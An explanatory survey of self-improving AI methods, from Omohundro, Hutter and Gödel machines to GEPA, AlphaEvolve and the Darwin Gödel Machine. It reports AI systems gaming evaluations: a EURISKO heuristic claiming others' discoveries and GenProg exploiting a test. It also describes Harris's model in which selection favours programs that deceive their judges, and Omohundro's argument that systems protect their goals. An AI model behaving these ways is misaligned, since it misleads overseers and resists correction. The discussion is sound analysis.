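A system doesn't need a front if the importance of each goal is already specified. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described such a system in a 2007 lecture, published as *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*. He argued that self-improvement would tend to make a system a rational agent in the economic sense. Such an agent has one utility function, which assigns a number to every possible future, and it chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

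Omohundro's main example is the trade-off between a program's size and its average running time. A program can run faster if it uses extra space, for instance to store answers that it would otherwise recalculate. At the extreme, the whole program becomes a table of answers. Omohundro draws the Pareto front, which is the shortest possible running time at each size, as a curve that falls steeply and then flattens, because each extra kilobyte generally saves less time than the one before.

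He then supposes that two programs share a fixed amount of space S, and that utility is the negative of their total running time. If the first program gets s kilobytes, the total time is T₁(s) + T₂(S − s). Setting the derivative to zero gives T₁′(s) = T₂′(S − s), so one more kilobyte would speed up both programs equally. If an extra kilobyte would speed up one program more than the other, moving space to that program would reduce the total time.

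For example, suppose one program takes 100/s milliseconds with s kilobytes, the other takes 400/s, and they share 30 kilobytes. An equal split gives a total of about 33.3 milliseconds. Giving 10 kilobytes to the first and 20 to the second reduces the total to 30 milliseconds, and an extra kilobyte would then save about one millisecond in either program.

Omohundro calls the general version the Resource Balance Principle. At the best allocation, a little more of any resource would add the same expected utility wherever the system put it. He applies this to memory, learning time, effort spent proving theorems, and the relative sizes of an animal's heart and lungs. The principle also limits how long a system should think about its decisions, since at some point acting has a higher expected utility than further thought.

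The calculation requires accurate curves that flatten as Omohundro assumes. Suppose instead that two programs each take 100 − s² milliseconds and share 10 kilobytes, so that each extra kilobyte saves more time than the last. The marginal gains are equal when each program gets 5 kilobytes, but this split gives the worst possible total, 150 milliseconds. Giving all the space to one program reduces the total to 100. A system that only balanced marginal gains would not find this better split, but one that compared the utility of every split would.

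### A menu or a single choice

A Pareto front gives a designer a set of trade-offs to choose from. The shop's owner may not know how much a kilobyte matters until they see that moving from A to B uses four more kilobytes and saves three milliseconds. If the shop buys scanners with more memory, the owner can choose again from the same set. The drawbacks are that part of the search effort goes to versions nobody will use, and that someone still has to choose.

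A utility function gives the designer a single option rather than a menu, but someone has to specify the preferences beforehand. This suits a system that modifies itself thousands of times, because a person can't choose from a menu at every step. However, a mistake in the stated preferences affects every choice, and the designer may never see the alternatives that would have revealed it.

Evolutionary search can aim at a single goal, as when AutoML-Zero evolved programs against one score. Reasoning can produce a range of options if a system can predict the size and speed of its own code. Such a system could compute a Pareto front by finding the fastest version that fits within each size limit. The fastest version is A for limits of 1 to 4 kilobytes, B for 5 to 8, and C for 9 or more.

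Zheng and Doerr name mathematical programming, which solves optimisation problems by calculation, as the other dominant approach to problems with several goals. *Worst-Case Complexity of High-Order Algorithms for Pareto-Front Reconstruction* (2025) analyses how much work such methods need. Evolutionary methods have the advantage that they need only scores for candidate solutions.

### Splitting one goal into several

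Extra goals can also help a search that has only one real goal. A search that accepts only improvements may get stuck at a local optimum, a candidate that no small change improves. Suppose the sorting program spends 5 milliseconds reading the orders and 5 sorting them. One edit stores the orders in a different format, which raises the reading time to 9 and lowers the sorting time to 2. The total rises from 10 to 11, so a search that compares only totals rejects the edit. If reading time and sorting time are separate goals, neither version dominates the other, and the search can keep both. A later edit might reduce the reading time for the new format to 4, for a total of 6.

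Experiments on an abstract test problem and on small travelling-salesman problems, where the task is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, have confirmed that extra goals can remove local optima. In some cases the extra goals also led to better solutions. However, Brockhoff, Friedrich and colleagues proved that adding goals to a standard test problem can make the search faster or slower, depending on which goals are added.

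GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, applies a similar idea to systems built on language models (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025). It is designed to improve a system's prompts while the models' parameters stay fixed. The overall aim is a high average score, but GEPA treats each task in a validation set as a separate goal.

In each round, GEPA picks a parent from its pool of candidates and runs it on a few training tasks. A language model reads the record of the run, including any error messages, and rewrites one of the parent's prompts. If the new version scores higher than its parent on the same tasks, GEPA tests it on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.

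GEPA picks a parent from the candidates that have the best score on at least one validation task. It removes any that another candidate dominates, then draws one of the rest at random, with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which it scores best. A prompt that is mediocre on average can therefore become a parent if it is the best on a single task. This rule is narrower than membership of the Pareto front, and would exclude version B of the sorting routine because it is second best on both goals. The restriction matters less when tasks are pass or fail, since every prompt that passes a task ties for the best score on it.

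Agrawal and colleagues compared this rule with two others, keeping the rest of the system the same. Greedy selection always used the candidate with the best average as the parent, and beam search kept a pool of the top four. They used Qwen3 8B, a small open language model. The tasks were answering questions from several documents (HotpotQA), following precise instructions (IFBench), checking claims (HoVer), and using an outside model without revealing private information (PUPA).

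| Selection rule | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 42.33 | 36.90 | 35.33 | 80.82 | 48.84 | – |
| Greedy | 58.33 | 30.44 | 45.33 | 85.45 | 54.89 | 6.05 |
| Beam search | 57.33 | 36.39 | 41.00 | 81.08 | 53.95 | 5.11 |
| Pareto | 62.33 | 38.61 | 52.33 | 91.85 | 61.28 | 12.44 |

Pareto selection gained about twice as much as greedy selection and was ahead on all four tasks. On IFBench, greedy selection did worse than the original prompts. In the greedy run that Agrawal and colleagues illustrate, the search found one better strategy early and used the rest of its budget trying to refine it, without success. The comparison covers only one language model, but it isolates the effect of the selection rule. This is important because similar final gains can come from different processes, as *Beneath the Surface* (2026) points out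 in an analysis of several agent-improvement methods.

GEPA's better-known result compares whole systems, so it can't isolate that effect. On six sets of tasks with the same model, GEPA averaged 54.85, while GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's parameters, averaged 48.91. However, GRPO did better on a set of competition mathematics problems. GEPA used about 3,900 trial runs per set on average, compared with 24,000 for GRPO. Most of GEPA's runs were for validation, which it needs to determine which candidate is best at what.

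According to *AdaGEPA* (2026), GEPA ends its search by returning the candidate with the highest average validation score, which is equivalent to a weighted sum with equal weights. A specialist may therefore be an ancestor of the final prompt but have no chance of being chosen itself.

Agrawal and colleagues also tried recombining specialists by taking the best version of each prompt from different lines of descent. This raised the average score for GPT-4.1 Mini from 65.22 to 66.36 but lowered it for Qwen3 8B from 54.85 to 52.40. They suspect the timing was wrong for Qwen3 8B, since recombination should help most once the lines have developed different strengths.

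## The case for systems that reason about their own changes

An evolutionary search identifies harmful changes by trying them. A system with an accurate model of itself could often predict the harm before making the change, and it could also look for faults that no test has exposed.

### Faults that have not yet caused harm

Omohundro made this argument in a series of talks. *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) describes a male bird that saw its reflection in a car's shiny bumper. The bird took the reflection for a rival and flew at it to drive it away, but the reflection always flew back. The bird kept this up for hours and returned every day for a month.

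If the species had evolved among such cars, males that ignored bumpers would have left more offspring than males that attacked them. Evolution corrects faults only in situations that arise, so a fault that does no harm today can persist. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, extends the point to markets, where competitors put pressure only on the weaknesses they currently exploit.

Omohundro's self-improving system would have formal models of its program, its programming language, the logic it reasons in and its hardware. It could use them to search for weaknesses before anything exploited them. The shop's sorting program, for instance, could work out that reversed lists are the worst case for insertion sort and prepare for them before one arrived.

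Omohundro defines a vulnerability as anything that uses up a system's resources with no benefit by the system's own standards. One example is a circular preference. A person who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley could drive around the loop forever. According to a theorem from economics, an agent with no such vulnerabilities must act as if it were maximising expected utility. Omohundro therefore expects self-improving systems to become rational agents in the economic sense.

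Omohundro (2008) also argues that such a system would protect its utility function. If an accidental mutation changed the function, all the system's later actions would serve a different goal. In one of his examples, a mutation turns an agent that loves books into one that burns them. To prevent this, a system might make many copies of its utility function and lock them away. He expects almost all self-improving systems to protect their utility functions, with a few exceptions, such as a system that adds a desire for retaliation to deter attackers.

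The argument shows what a self-improving system would have reason to do, but not how well it could do it. Omohundro adds the condition that removing a fault must not use too many resources. The number of possible situations is practically unlimited, and a system can't find a fault that its model of itself leaves out.

Finding faults by inspection is also hard. Omohundro recalls about 30 lines of code for running programs in parallel. Fifteen researchers and graduate students examined them for six months before someone noticed that a rare sequence of events would make the code fail. He took this as evidence that people should leave such judgements to systems that can prove their code correct. In 2007, he knew of at least five groups working on self-improving systems of this kind, but none had built one.

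### How slowly a mutation spreads

Another argument for reasoning starts from the slowness of natural selection. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, uses a standard formula from population genetics. Suppose a mutation gives its carriers 1 + s times as many children as other members of a population of size N. If the mutation spreads at all, the average number of generations it needs to reach everyone is about

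2 ln(N)/s

For a 3% advantage in a population of 100,000, this comes to 768 generations. A population of 500,000 takes only slightly longer, 875 generations.

The formula can be derived with a simplified calculation. In each generation, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1 + s. It starts at about 1/N, when there is a single carrier, and reaches about N when there is a single non-carrier. The ratio must therefore grow by a factor of about N², which takes about ln(N²)/ln(1 + s) generations. For small s, this is close to 2 ln(N)/s.

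Most beneficial mutations disappear before they spread, because their first few carriers may die without children. A new mutation with advantage s has a probability of only about 2s of spreading through the population, or 6% for a 3% advantage. In a population of a million, with one copying error per 100 million DNA letters per generation, a particular mutation appears about once every 100 generations. On average it would have to appear about 17 times before it took hold, which would take some 1,700 generations. Spreading would then take another 921 generations.

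Changes that depend on each other are even harder for evolution to produce. Suppose mutation B gives a 5% advantage to organisms that already have mutation A, and none to the rest. If only 1% of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05% and its probability of spreading is 0.1%, so B has little chance until A is common. A programmer, by contrast, can design a mechanism with 100 interdependent parts in an afternoon. Yudkowsky credits programmers' ability to design one part in anticipation of another, learn from a single test, and concentrate on the part that is causing trouble.

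The formula for spreading applies to organisms that pass on genes only by having children. Software can copy a good candidate much faster. In the earlier example with tournaments of ten, the best of 100 programs has about ten copies after one round. If these stay unchanged and equally good, they win about 65 of the next 100 tournaments and nearly all of those in the round after. The figure of 768 generations is therefore a poor guide to the speed of an evolutionary algorithm. Making several dependent changes at once is still difficult in software, because a blind operator has to find each one by chance.

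Readers of Yudkowsky's post also objected that random trials may be worthwhile if each uses little enough computing power, and that reasoning can outperform evolution only when the reasoner knows enough about the problem. Yudkowsky accepted in the same discussion that genetic algorithms can compete with people at designing short programs with clear criteria for success, but he thought they failed at anything much larger.

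### The cost of thinking

In *Intelligent design and genetic algorithms*, Tyler gives an argument that doesn't depend on biology. He uses "intelligent design" to mean design by an intelligent agent, not the religious doctrine. Such an agent can use any search method, including a genetic algorithm, so it might seem that the agent can never do worse than the algorithm alone.

Tyler concedes that this argument is too hasty, because intelligence takes computation. A genetic algorithm might solve the problem while the agent is still deciding what to do. Suppose the sorting program can test an edit in 5 milliseconds, or produce a good one with ten minutes of analysis. If one random edit in 10,000 is good, blind testing finds one in about 50 seconds on average, but if only one in a billion is good, it takes about 58 days.

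Tyler expects intelligence to be worth using in all but a tiny fraction of cases. He offers little evidence for this proportion, which depends on how much effort the tests take and how rare the good changes are. But an agent that doesn't know whether random variation or directed reasoning will be faster can split its time equally between them, and it will then take at most about twice as long as the faster method would have taken alone.

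### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Computer scientists have designed systems in which the reasoning consists of formal proof. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, divides a computer's time between solving a problem and looking for proofs that another program would solve it faster. The user supplies a formal description of the problem, or a slow program that already solves it. Three processes then run in parallel:

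- The first gets 10% of the time. It generates every possible proof in a formal system and picks out those showing that some program solves the problem within a stated time limit.
- The second also gets 10%. It calculates what these time limits amount to for the input at hand.
- The third gets 80%. It runs the program with the lowest limit found so far, first for one step, then for two, four, eight and so on, switching whenever a program with a lower limit turns up.

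Let p be any program that provably solves the problem, and let t(x) be a provable limit on its running time for input x. Hutter proved that his algorithm takes at most

5 t(x) + d × (the time needed to calculate t(x)) + c

The constants d and c depend on p but not on x. If the limit is quick to calculate, then for large enough inputs the algorithm is at most about five times slower than the fastest program with such a proof. Nobody needs to know that program in advance. For example, nobody knew whether two n × n matrices could be multiplied in time proportional to n² log n. If a provably correct program of that speed exists, Hutter's algorithm runs within a factor of five of its speed on large matrices.

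The difficulty is the constant c, which covers the time needed to find the proof. Hutter's search may have to generate almost every shorter proof first, and the number of candidates roughly doubles with each extra bit of length. A 1,000-bit proof can have about 2 × 10³⁰¹ candidates. For any problem of practical size, a user would do better with an ordinary program.

*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) emphasises that Hutter's method searches through proofs instead of programs. The method can therefore reject a fast program that gives wrong answers without running it. But the proof search itself stays fixed, however slow it is.

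### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes a system whose initial program has two parts. One deals with the outside world and can be any conventional learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs that a particular rewrite of the whole program, including the proof searcher itself, would be useful. The goal is to maximise a utility function, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

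The machine works as follows:

1. It starts with axioms, which are statements that it assumes to be true. They describe how its hardware changes from one step to the next, how its environment may respond to its actions, what actions cost, and how to calculate utility. They also describe its own initial program. This is not circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing a copy of itself.
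2. The proof searcher runs short programs called proof techniques. A technique can propose a new program, which Schmidhuber calls a switchprog, and try to build a proof about it. It can add to the proof only by quoting an axiom, applying a rule of logic or recording an observation of the machine's current state, so it can't insert an invalid step.
3. After a technique adds a line to its proof, it can ask the machine to check whether the line is a target theorem. This theorem states that switching to the proposed program at a particular time, t₁, gives higher utility than continuing with the present one.
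4. If the theorem is there and enough time remains before t₁, the machine hands control to the new program. That program can rewrite any of the machine's software, including the proof searcher.

In symbols, the target theorem is

u(switch at t₁) > u(do not switch at t₁)

Here u is the expected utility, given the state of the machine and its environment. If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps looking for other rewrites, so the right-hand side includes the value of everything it might find later. This is why Schmidhuber calls the rewrite "globally optimal". He proves that, if the axioms are consistent, making the rewrite now has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative.

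Suppose a rewrite would make the shop's program 10% faster but delete its proof searcher. A rule that accepted any immediate gain would allow this. A Gödel machine would adopt the rewrite only if it could prove that the extra speed was worth more than all the improvements the searcher would otherwise find. It could also accept a rewrite that slowed the program at first, if it could prove that a later benefit would outweigh the slowdown.

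"Globally optimal" is relative to what this machine, with its initial proof searcher and limited resources, would go on to find, so the new program may not be the best possible one. The claim also depends on the axioms. If they describe the hardware or the environment wrongly, the machine may prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

A Gödel machine can change its utility function only after proving that the change is better according to the old function. This requirement is a form of the protection that Omohundro predicts.

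### Generate-and-test over proofs

A Gödel machine adopts rewrites because of proofs, but it initially finds those proofs by generate-and-test. It generates candidate proof techniques and checks whether they produce a target theorem. This initial search uses a version of Levin search, which gives more running time to shorter programs.

Each technique w has an initial probability P(w). If w consists of l instructions, each drawn from K possibilities, P(w) might be 1/Kˡ. The search proceeds in phases i = 1, 2, 3, …. In phase i, it runs every technique with P(w) of at least 1/2ⁱ for up to 2ⁱP(w) steps, then undoes its effects. A technique with a probability of 1/1,024 therefore gets up to one step in phase 10 and up to 1,024 steps in phase 20.

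This search is systematic rather than random, but at first only a preference for short techniques guides it. Schmidhuber proves that it takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest suitable technique, but the constant is proportional to 1/P(w). For a technique of 20 instructions, each chosen from ten possible ones, 1/P(w) is 10²⁰. He answers that the machine can use its first successful proofs to improve the search, for instance by changing the probabilities or reusing techniques that have worked.

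Searching for proofs is also worthwhile in some cases because a proof lets the machine compare strategies without carrying them out. If the goal is to maximise reward over a lifetime, fully testing one strategy takes a lifetime, so the machine could test only one. Checking a finished proof is quick. The machine can still use test results by recording what a program produced as a theorem. Schmidhuber notes that running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does.

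### Useful changes without proofs

The main practical objection to the Gödel machine is that useful changes can rarely be proved useful. To prove that a new sorting routine is faster, the shop's program would need axioms describing its processor, its memory and the orders it will receive. It might test the routine in a second but never find a proof. Successors such as the Darwin Gödel Machine therefore rely on tests instead.

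Schmidhuber accepts that the machine cannot make some useful rewrites. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic, if its axioms can be listed mechanically, leaves some true statements unprovable. A machine with limited time and memory will also miss proofs that are too long to find. One can construct environments in which the machine never proves any target theorem.

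Schmidhuber replies that the machine doesn't need to calculate the exact utility of a rewrite, only to show that it is higher than the utility of carrying on. It may be easy to prove, for instance, that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to make the change. Small changes may also be easier to justify than complete redesigns. In his example, a machine that must avoid hunger has an empty fridge at 8 p.m., and the shops close at 8.30. It can prove that it should leave now even if it hasn't worked out the best route.

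An alternative target theorem requires only that a rewrite does not make things worse. Proofs are also possible in principle under uncertainty, since the axioms can include probability theory and the proofs can concern expected values.

Schmidhuber also argues that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, people can't do much about it either. This is less convincing, because engineers regularly adopt changes that they have tested but can't prove useful. The Gödel machine's first program could do the same within its own learning algorithm, but those improvements would then depend on tests, and proofs would help only where the machine could find them.

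### Trusting a successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a different obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). It arises when a system that acts only on proofs considers building a successor that follows the same rule.

Löb's theorem applies to any formal system T that is strong enough to prove basic facts about arithmetic and about its own proofs. For any statement φ, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T also proves φ. T can therefore prove that its proofs of φ would be trustworthy only if it can prove φ itself. For example, a consistent T can't prove that a proof of 0 = 1 would be trustworthy, because it would then also prove 0 = 1.

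Suppose that a system takes an action only if T proves the action safe, and that it is considering replacing itself with a faster successor that follows the same rule. The system can't check all of the successor's actions in advance, because the successor is meant to find actions that the system hasn't considered. It can prove that the successor will take only actions that T proves safe. But to conclude that those actions are safe, it must assume that whatever T proves is true, and Löb's theorem prevents it from proving this in general.

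Adding an axiom that everything T proves is true doesn't solve the problem, because the resulting stronger system, T+, can justify a successor that uses T but not one that uses T+. If each generation can justify only a successor that uses a weaker system than its own, reasoning power declines at every step. An axiom stating that all of a system's own proofs are trustworthy, including those that use the axiom, would make the system inconsistent.

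The problem seems to affect the Gödel machine too. Schmidhuber argues that the machine stays safe over many generations because a target theorem already takes all later rewrites into account, so a rewrite that passes is good for everything that follows. This explains what such a proof would guarantee, but Löb's theorem makes it doubtful that the machine can find one. Suppose a rewrite makes the proof searcher twice as fast. To show that this is useful, the machine has to show that finding proofs sooner leads to better rewrites, which requires showing that its proofs are reliable. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, but if they are, the machine can't prove it from those axioms.

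A machine with a limited lifetime could in principle check every proof its successor would have time to write, but it would then have to do the successor's work in advance. Another reply is to give up certainty. Schmidhuber suggests that probabilistic machines avoid some consistency problems, because a mismatched observation doesn't contradict a prediction with a probability below 1. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle within formal logic, but regarded them as a partial solution. They left open how a self-modifying system that reasons with probabilities should decide which successors to approve.

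Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about a successor that reasons as it does. It does not show that successors will be unsafe or rule out good evidence for trusting them. A system that accepts tests or statistical evidence can still approve such a successor, but without the guarantee a proof would give.

### Selection among designed descendants

Even if AI systems design their successors by reasoning, people may still choose which ones to run. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this situation. Standard models of biological evolution assume that mutations are small, random and approximately reversible. Harris instead uses a tree of possible programs, in which each program has some probability of designing each of its possible successors. A successor may have little in common with its parent, and no lineage returns to an earlier program.

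People can't control which successors a program proposes, but they control how much computation each program's descendants receive. Harris calls this amount the program's fitness. It might depend on how well the program performs its tasks or on what people think of it.

Long-term success in the model depends on how a lineage grows over many generations. Harris measures this with the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's descendants multiply in each generation. Suppose program X has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program Y has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After ten generations, X has 3 descendants in the population and Y has 512. A program that is good at designing successors can therefore displace one that performs better today.

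Random mutation also makes long-term success depend on more than immediate fitness, but for a different reason. In the biological model that Harris uses for comparison, a population on a low, broad fitness peak can outcompete one on a higher, narrower peak, because mutations push most offspring off the narrow peak. With ten traits and mutations as large as the narrow peak is wide, the population's growth factor there is 0.8% of the peak's height. On a peak ten times as wide, the growth factor is 61% of the height, so the population there would win even if its peak were half as high. Experiments on viruses have confirmed that this effect, called survival of the flattest, can occur. A program that designs its successors need not lose offspring in this way, but it could still design them badly.

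Directed design does not guarantee progress. If each program in a lineage designs only one successor, and each successor is worse than the last, fitness can fall to zero. Harris examines two conditions that limit such declines.

The weaker condition requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a successor as fit as itself. The long-run geometric mean of the population's fitness is then at least ηf*, where f* is the highest fitness that any program can reach or approach. This lower bound is low if η is small. For example, it is only 0.2 if η is 0.1 and f* is 2. The population's average fitness may also keep rising and falling.

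The stronger condition, which Harris calls η-locking, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only locked copies. If fitness has an upper limit, the population's average fitness then converges to f*. With the same numbers, locked copies at the highest fitness double every generation. At least a tenth of the offspring of unlocked programs are locked copies, so the unlocked population grows by a factor of at most 1.8. Locked copies eventually make up almost the whole population, so redesign nearly stops. If fitness has no upper limit, programs with very low fitness can keep appearing in large numbers.

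High fitness is good for people only if it reflects what they value. Harris considers a case in which a program's fitness is the sum of two contributions, one from being useful and one from deceiving the people who judge it. He assumes that η-locking holds, that each contribution has an upper limit, and that programs can approach both limits at once. Selection then drives both contributions to their maximum. If usefulness is worth up to 10 and deception up to 2, a program that maximises both has a fitness of 12, while an equally useful honest program has 10. If the two programs start with equal numbers of locked copies, the deceptive copies would outnumber the honest ones by about 95 to 1 after 25 generations.

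The result depends on these assumptions. If deception used resources that useful work also needed, programs might be unable to approach both limits, and selection would favour whatever combination had the highest total. The model also leaves out communication between AI systems, programs that merge code from several lineages, and systems that adapt their designs in response to people or rivals. It shows that selection can favour deception even when no mutation is random, but not that AI systems will become deceptive. A system that perfectly preserved its utility function would still be subject to this selection, because people might give more computation to a lineage with a different utility function.

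Harris suggests basing fitness on objective tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the advantage of deceiving human judges, but programs could still exploit flaws in the tests, as GenProg did when it returned an empty list.

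## The case for variation guided by learned knowledge

Defenders of this position keep the evolutionary loop, including its tests, but use existing knowledge to shape the candidates that enter it.

### AM and EURISKO

Douglas Lenat built two early programs of this kind. AM, which he completed in 1976, explored elementary mathematics. It started with about a hundred basic concepts, such as sets and lists, and a large collection of heuristics, which are rules of thumb for deciding what to try next. One heuristic was to weaken a definition that hardly anything satisfied. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat calls them "compiled hindsight" because they sum up what worked before.

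AM represented concepts as short programs in the language Lisp and often made new concepts by altering old ones. Its test for whether two lists were equal compared their first items, then applied the same test to the remaining items. AM removed the comparison of first items, which left a test that accepted any two lists of the same length, and used the result to develop the concept of number. It later rediscovered multiplication and prime numbers.

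After a while, AM stopped making interesting discoveries. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attribute this to its inability to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Lenat had written its heuristics for sets and similar concepts, and they gave less guidance about numbers.

EURISKO, his next program, therefore treated heuristics as another subject to explore. It recorded when each heuristic applied, what it did and how valuable it had been, so one heuristic could alter another. Suppose the shop's sorting program has a rule that changes a number somewhere in the code, and the rule's record shows that it helps only inside loops. A second rule could use this record to produce a version that changes only numbers inside loops.

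Lenat (1983) applied EURISKO to eight subjects, including three-dimensional computer chips, naval fleets and heuristics themselves. Fleets he designed with it won a national war-game tournament two years in a row. But one heuristic that EURISKO created reached nearly the highest possible value by finding other heuristics' valuable discoveries and adding its own name to the list of discoverers.

EURISKO stalled as well, and Lenat and Brown came to think that AM's success had depended heavily on Lisp. Lisp has roots in mathematics, so a small change to a short Lisp function often produces another meaningful mathematical function. Fleet and chip design had no such language, so Lenat had to design a representation for each subject in which small changes would make sense. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, draws the same lesson, that a discovery program needs a close connection between the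 form of its representation and what it means. A program must also maintain this connection as it builds new concepts on old ones, but AM could only use the knowledge built into Lisp, not extend it.

### Why evolution did not stall

*Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) compares AM with biological evolution. Both search for something useful, build it into a structure and then search for additions to that structure. A larger structure has more possible changes, so each success makes the next search harder. Hall argues that evolution should therefore have stalled at single-celled life. Since evolution went on to produce animals, he concludes that something keeps shrinking the space it has to search.

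The search space grows especially fast with program size when an improvement needs several changes at once. If a program has 100 parts with ten alternatives each, there are about 160 million ways to change three of them. A program with 1,000 such parts has about 166 billion, roughly a thousand times as many.

This argument depends on how much searching evolution could do. Evolution has had more than three billion years and enormous populations of microbes, so it might have achieved a lot without any special technique. Hall doesn't say what the technique is, but he thinks programmers could probably adapt it if someone identified it. He notes that genetic programming has so far hit the same kind of ceiling as AM and EURISKO.

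Biologists who study evolvability, the capacity to produce useful variation, have proposed what the technique might be. Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart call their theory facilitated variation. In a developing limb, muscle cells move in and attach to the bones, nerves grow towards the muscles, and blood vessels grow towards tissue short of oxygen. If a mutation lengthens a bone, the muscles, nerves and blood vessels adjust without mutations of their own, so a change that would have required several coordinated mutations requires only one. In the program with 100 parts, needing one change instead of several would reduce the number of possibilities from 160 million to 1,000.

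In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon used simulated evolution to design logic circuits for a goal that kept switching between two tasks with the same subproblems. The circuits developed separate modules for the subproblems and could adapt to a switch within a few generations. Mutations remained random, but past selection had given the circuits a structure in which they were more likely to help.

Such a structure may also limit what evolution can reach. Hall describes a general argument that any learning system must favour some solutions over others. A stronger preference makes learning faster but less general, and more likely to get stuck at a local optimum. A process that adapts limbs easily may be little help in producing anything else.

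### A language model as a variation operator

Before language models, researchers in genetic programming built knowledge into their variation operators by hand. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) describes operators that insert whole blocks of code, such as an if/else statement, instead of single characters. A language model learns much more of this knowledge by training on human-written code.

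To use a language model for mutation, the software puts a parent program into a prompt, often with its score and a request for an improvement. The model writes a new version or a list of edits, and the software sends the result to the evaluator.

In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) used a model trained on code changes and their commit messages, the short notes in which programmers describe their changes. The model could therefore imitate how people edit programs. In an early experiment, the researchers inserted between one and five bugs into a short program that determines whether an odd number of its four inputs are 1. Each operator had to fix all the bugs in a single mutation.

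Random mutation succeeded exponentially less often as the number of bugs rose, and produced no working program when there were five. The model's success rate dropped noticeably only at the fifth bug. If a random edit has one chance in 1,000 of fixing a particular bug, five independent edits have one chance in 10¹⁵ of fixing all five. A model can instead infer the program's overall purpose and make several related changes together.

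This was an easy case for the model because the program is a standard exercise and the training data probably contained many correct versions. The main experiment used Sodarace, which simulates robots made from weights and springs and was not in the original model's training data. Combined with MAP-Elites, the model produced hundreds of thousands of Python programs that generated working robots. The researchers then used these programs to train a new model that could design a robot for a particular terrain.

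A language model can also recombine programs. *Language Model Crossover* (2023) describes an experiment, also in Sodarace, that put several parent programs into one prompt and had the model continue the pattern. The experiment started with seven existing programs and used three sizes of the CodeGen model. Results generally improved with more parents in the prompt. Conventional recombination often breaks programs because it cuts them at chosen points and swaps the pieces, whereas a language model can write a child that resembles its parents and still runs.

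### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses this operator in a full evolutionary search. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describe the loop:

1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
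3. Language models write modifications to the code.
4. AlphaEvolve runs the modified programs and scores them with the evaluator.
5. It adds the highest-ranking correct programs to the database and returns to step 2.

The database preserves variety with an island model, in which several populations evolve separately and occasionally exchange members, and with MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each type. A type might be a range of program lengths, so a short routine for the shop's handheld scanner doesn't have to compete with a longer, faster one.

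The starting program can be naive, but the rest of the setup requires expert knowledge. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months refining their instructions and scoring. They often noticed a missing constraint only after seeing the results. A shop owner might likewise see the search produce a fast routine that shuffles orders from the same day, and only then remember that those orders must stay in their original sequence.

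Google DeepMind also ran ablations on AlphaEvolve, removing or weakening one component at a time to see how much it contributed. The test problems were finding faster ways to multiply matrices and finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one. One ablation gave the language model the same starting program every time, so it could not build on earlier successes. Others removed the background information from the prompts, stopped the system from evolving its own instructions, limited which parts of the code it could change, or used only a smaller language model. Each change made the results worse, so the search benefited from both accumulated results and better-informed proposals.

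*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix-multiplication code among AlphaEvolve's applications. Google DeepMind reported that one improved matrix routine cut training time by 1% for Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve uses. AlphaEvolve thus contributed slightly to the development of its own language models, although people chose the task and put the result into use.

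Other teams have built systems similar to AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source one that uses freely available models and matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve mostly improves programs other than itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied the same approach to a coding agent's own code. A new testing tool may help an agent with one language model and confuse it with another, so their system, the DGM, tests every change:

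1. It chooses a parent from an archive that initially contains one simple agent.
2. A separate language model reads the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make the improvement. The edited copy is its child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks. If it shows that it can still edit code, it goes on to a larger set.
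5. If the child runs and can edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

To choose a parent, the DGM gives each agent a weight. If an agent solves a fraction α of its tasks and has n working children, its weight is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent's probability of becoming a parent is its weight divided by the total for all eligible agents. Suppose the archive contains three agents. The first solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children, so its weight is 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.10. The second solves 40% and has no working children, so its weight is 0.27. The third solves 20% and also has no working children, so its weight is 0.05. Their probabilities are 24%, 65% and 11%. The second agent is the most likely parent because the DGM has already tried four working modifications of the first.

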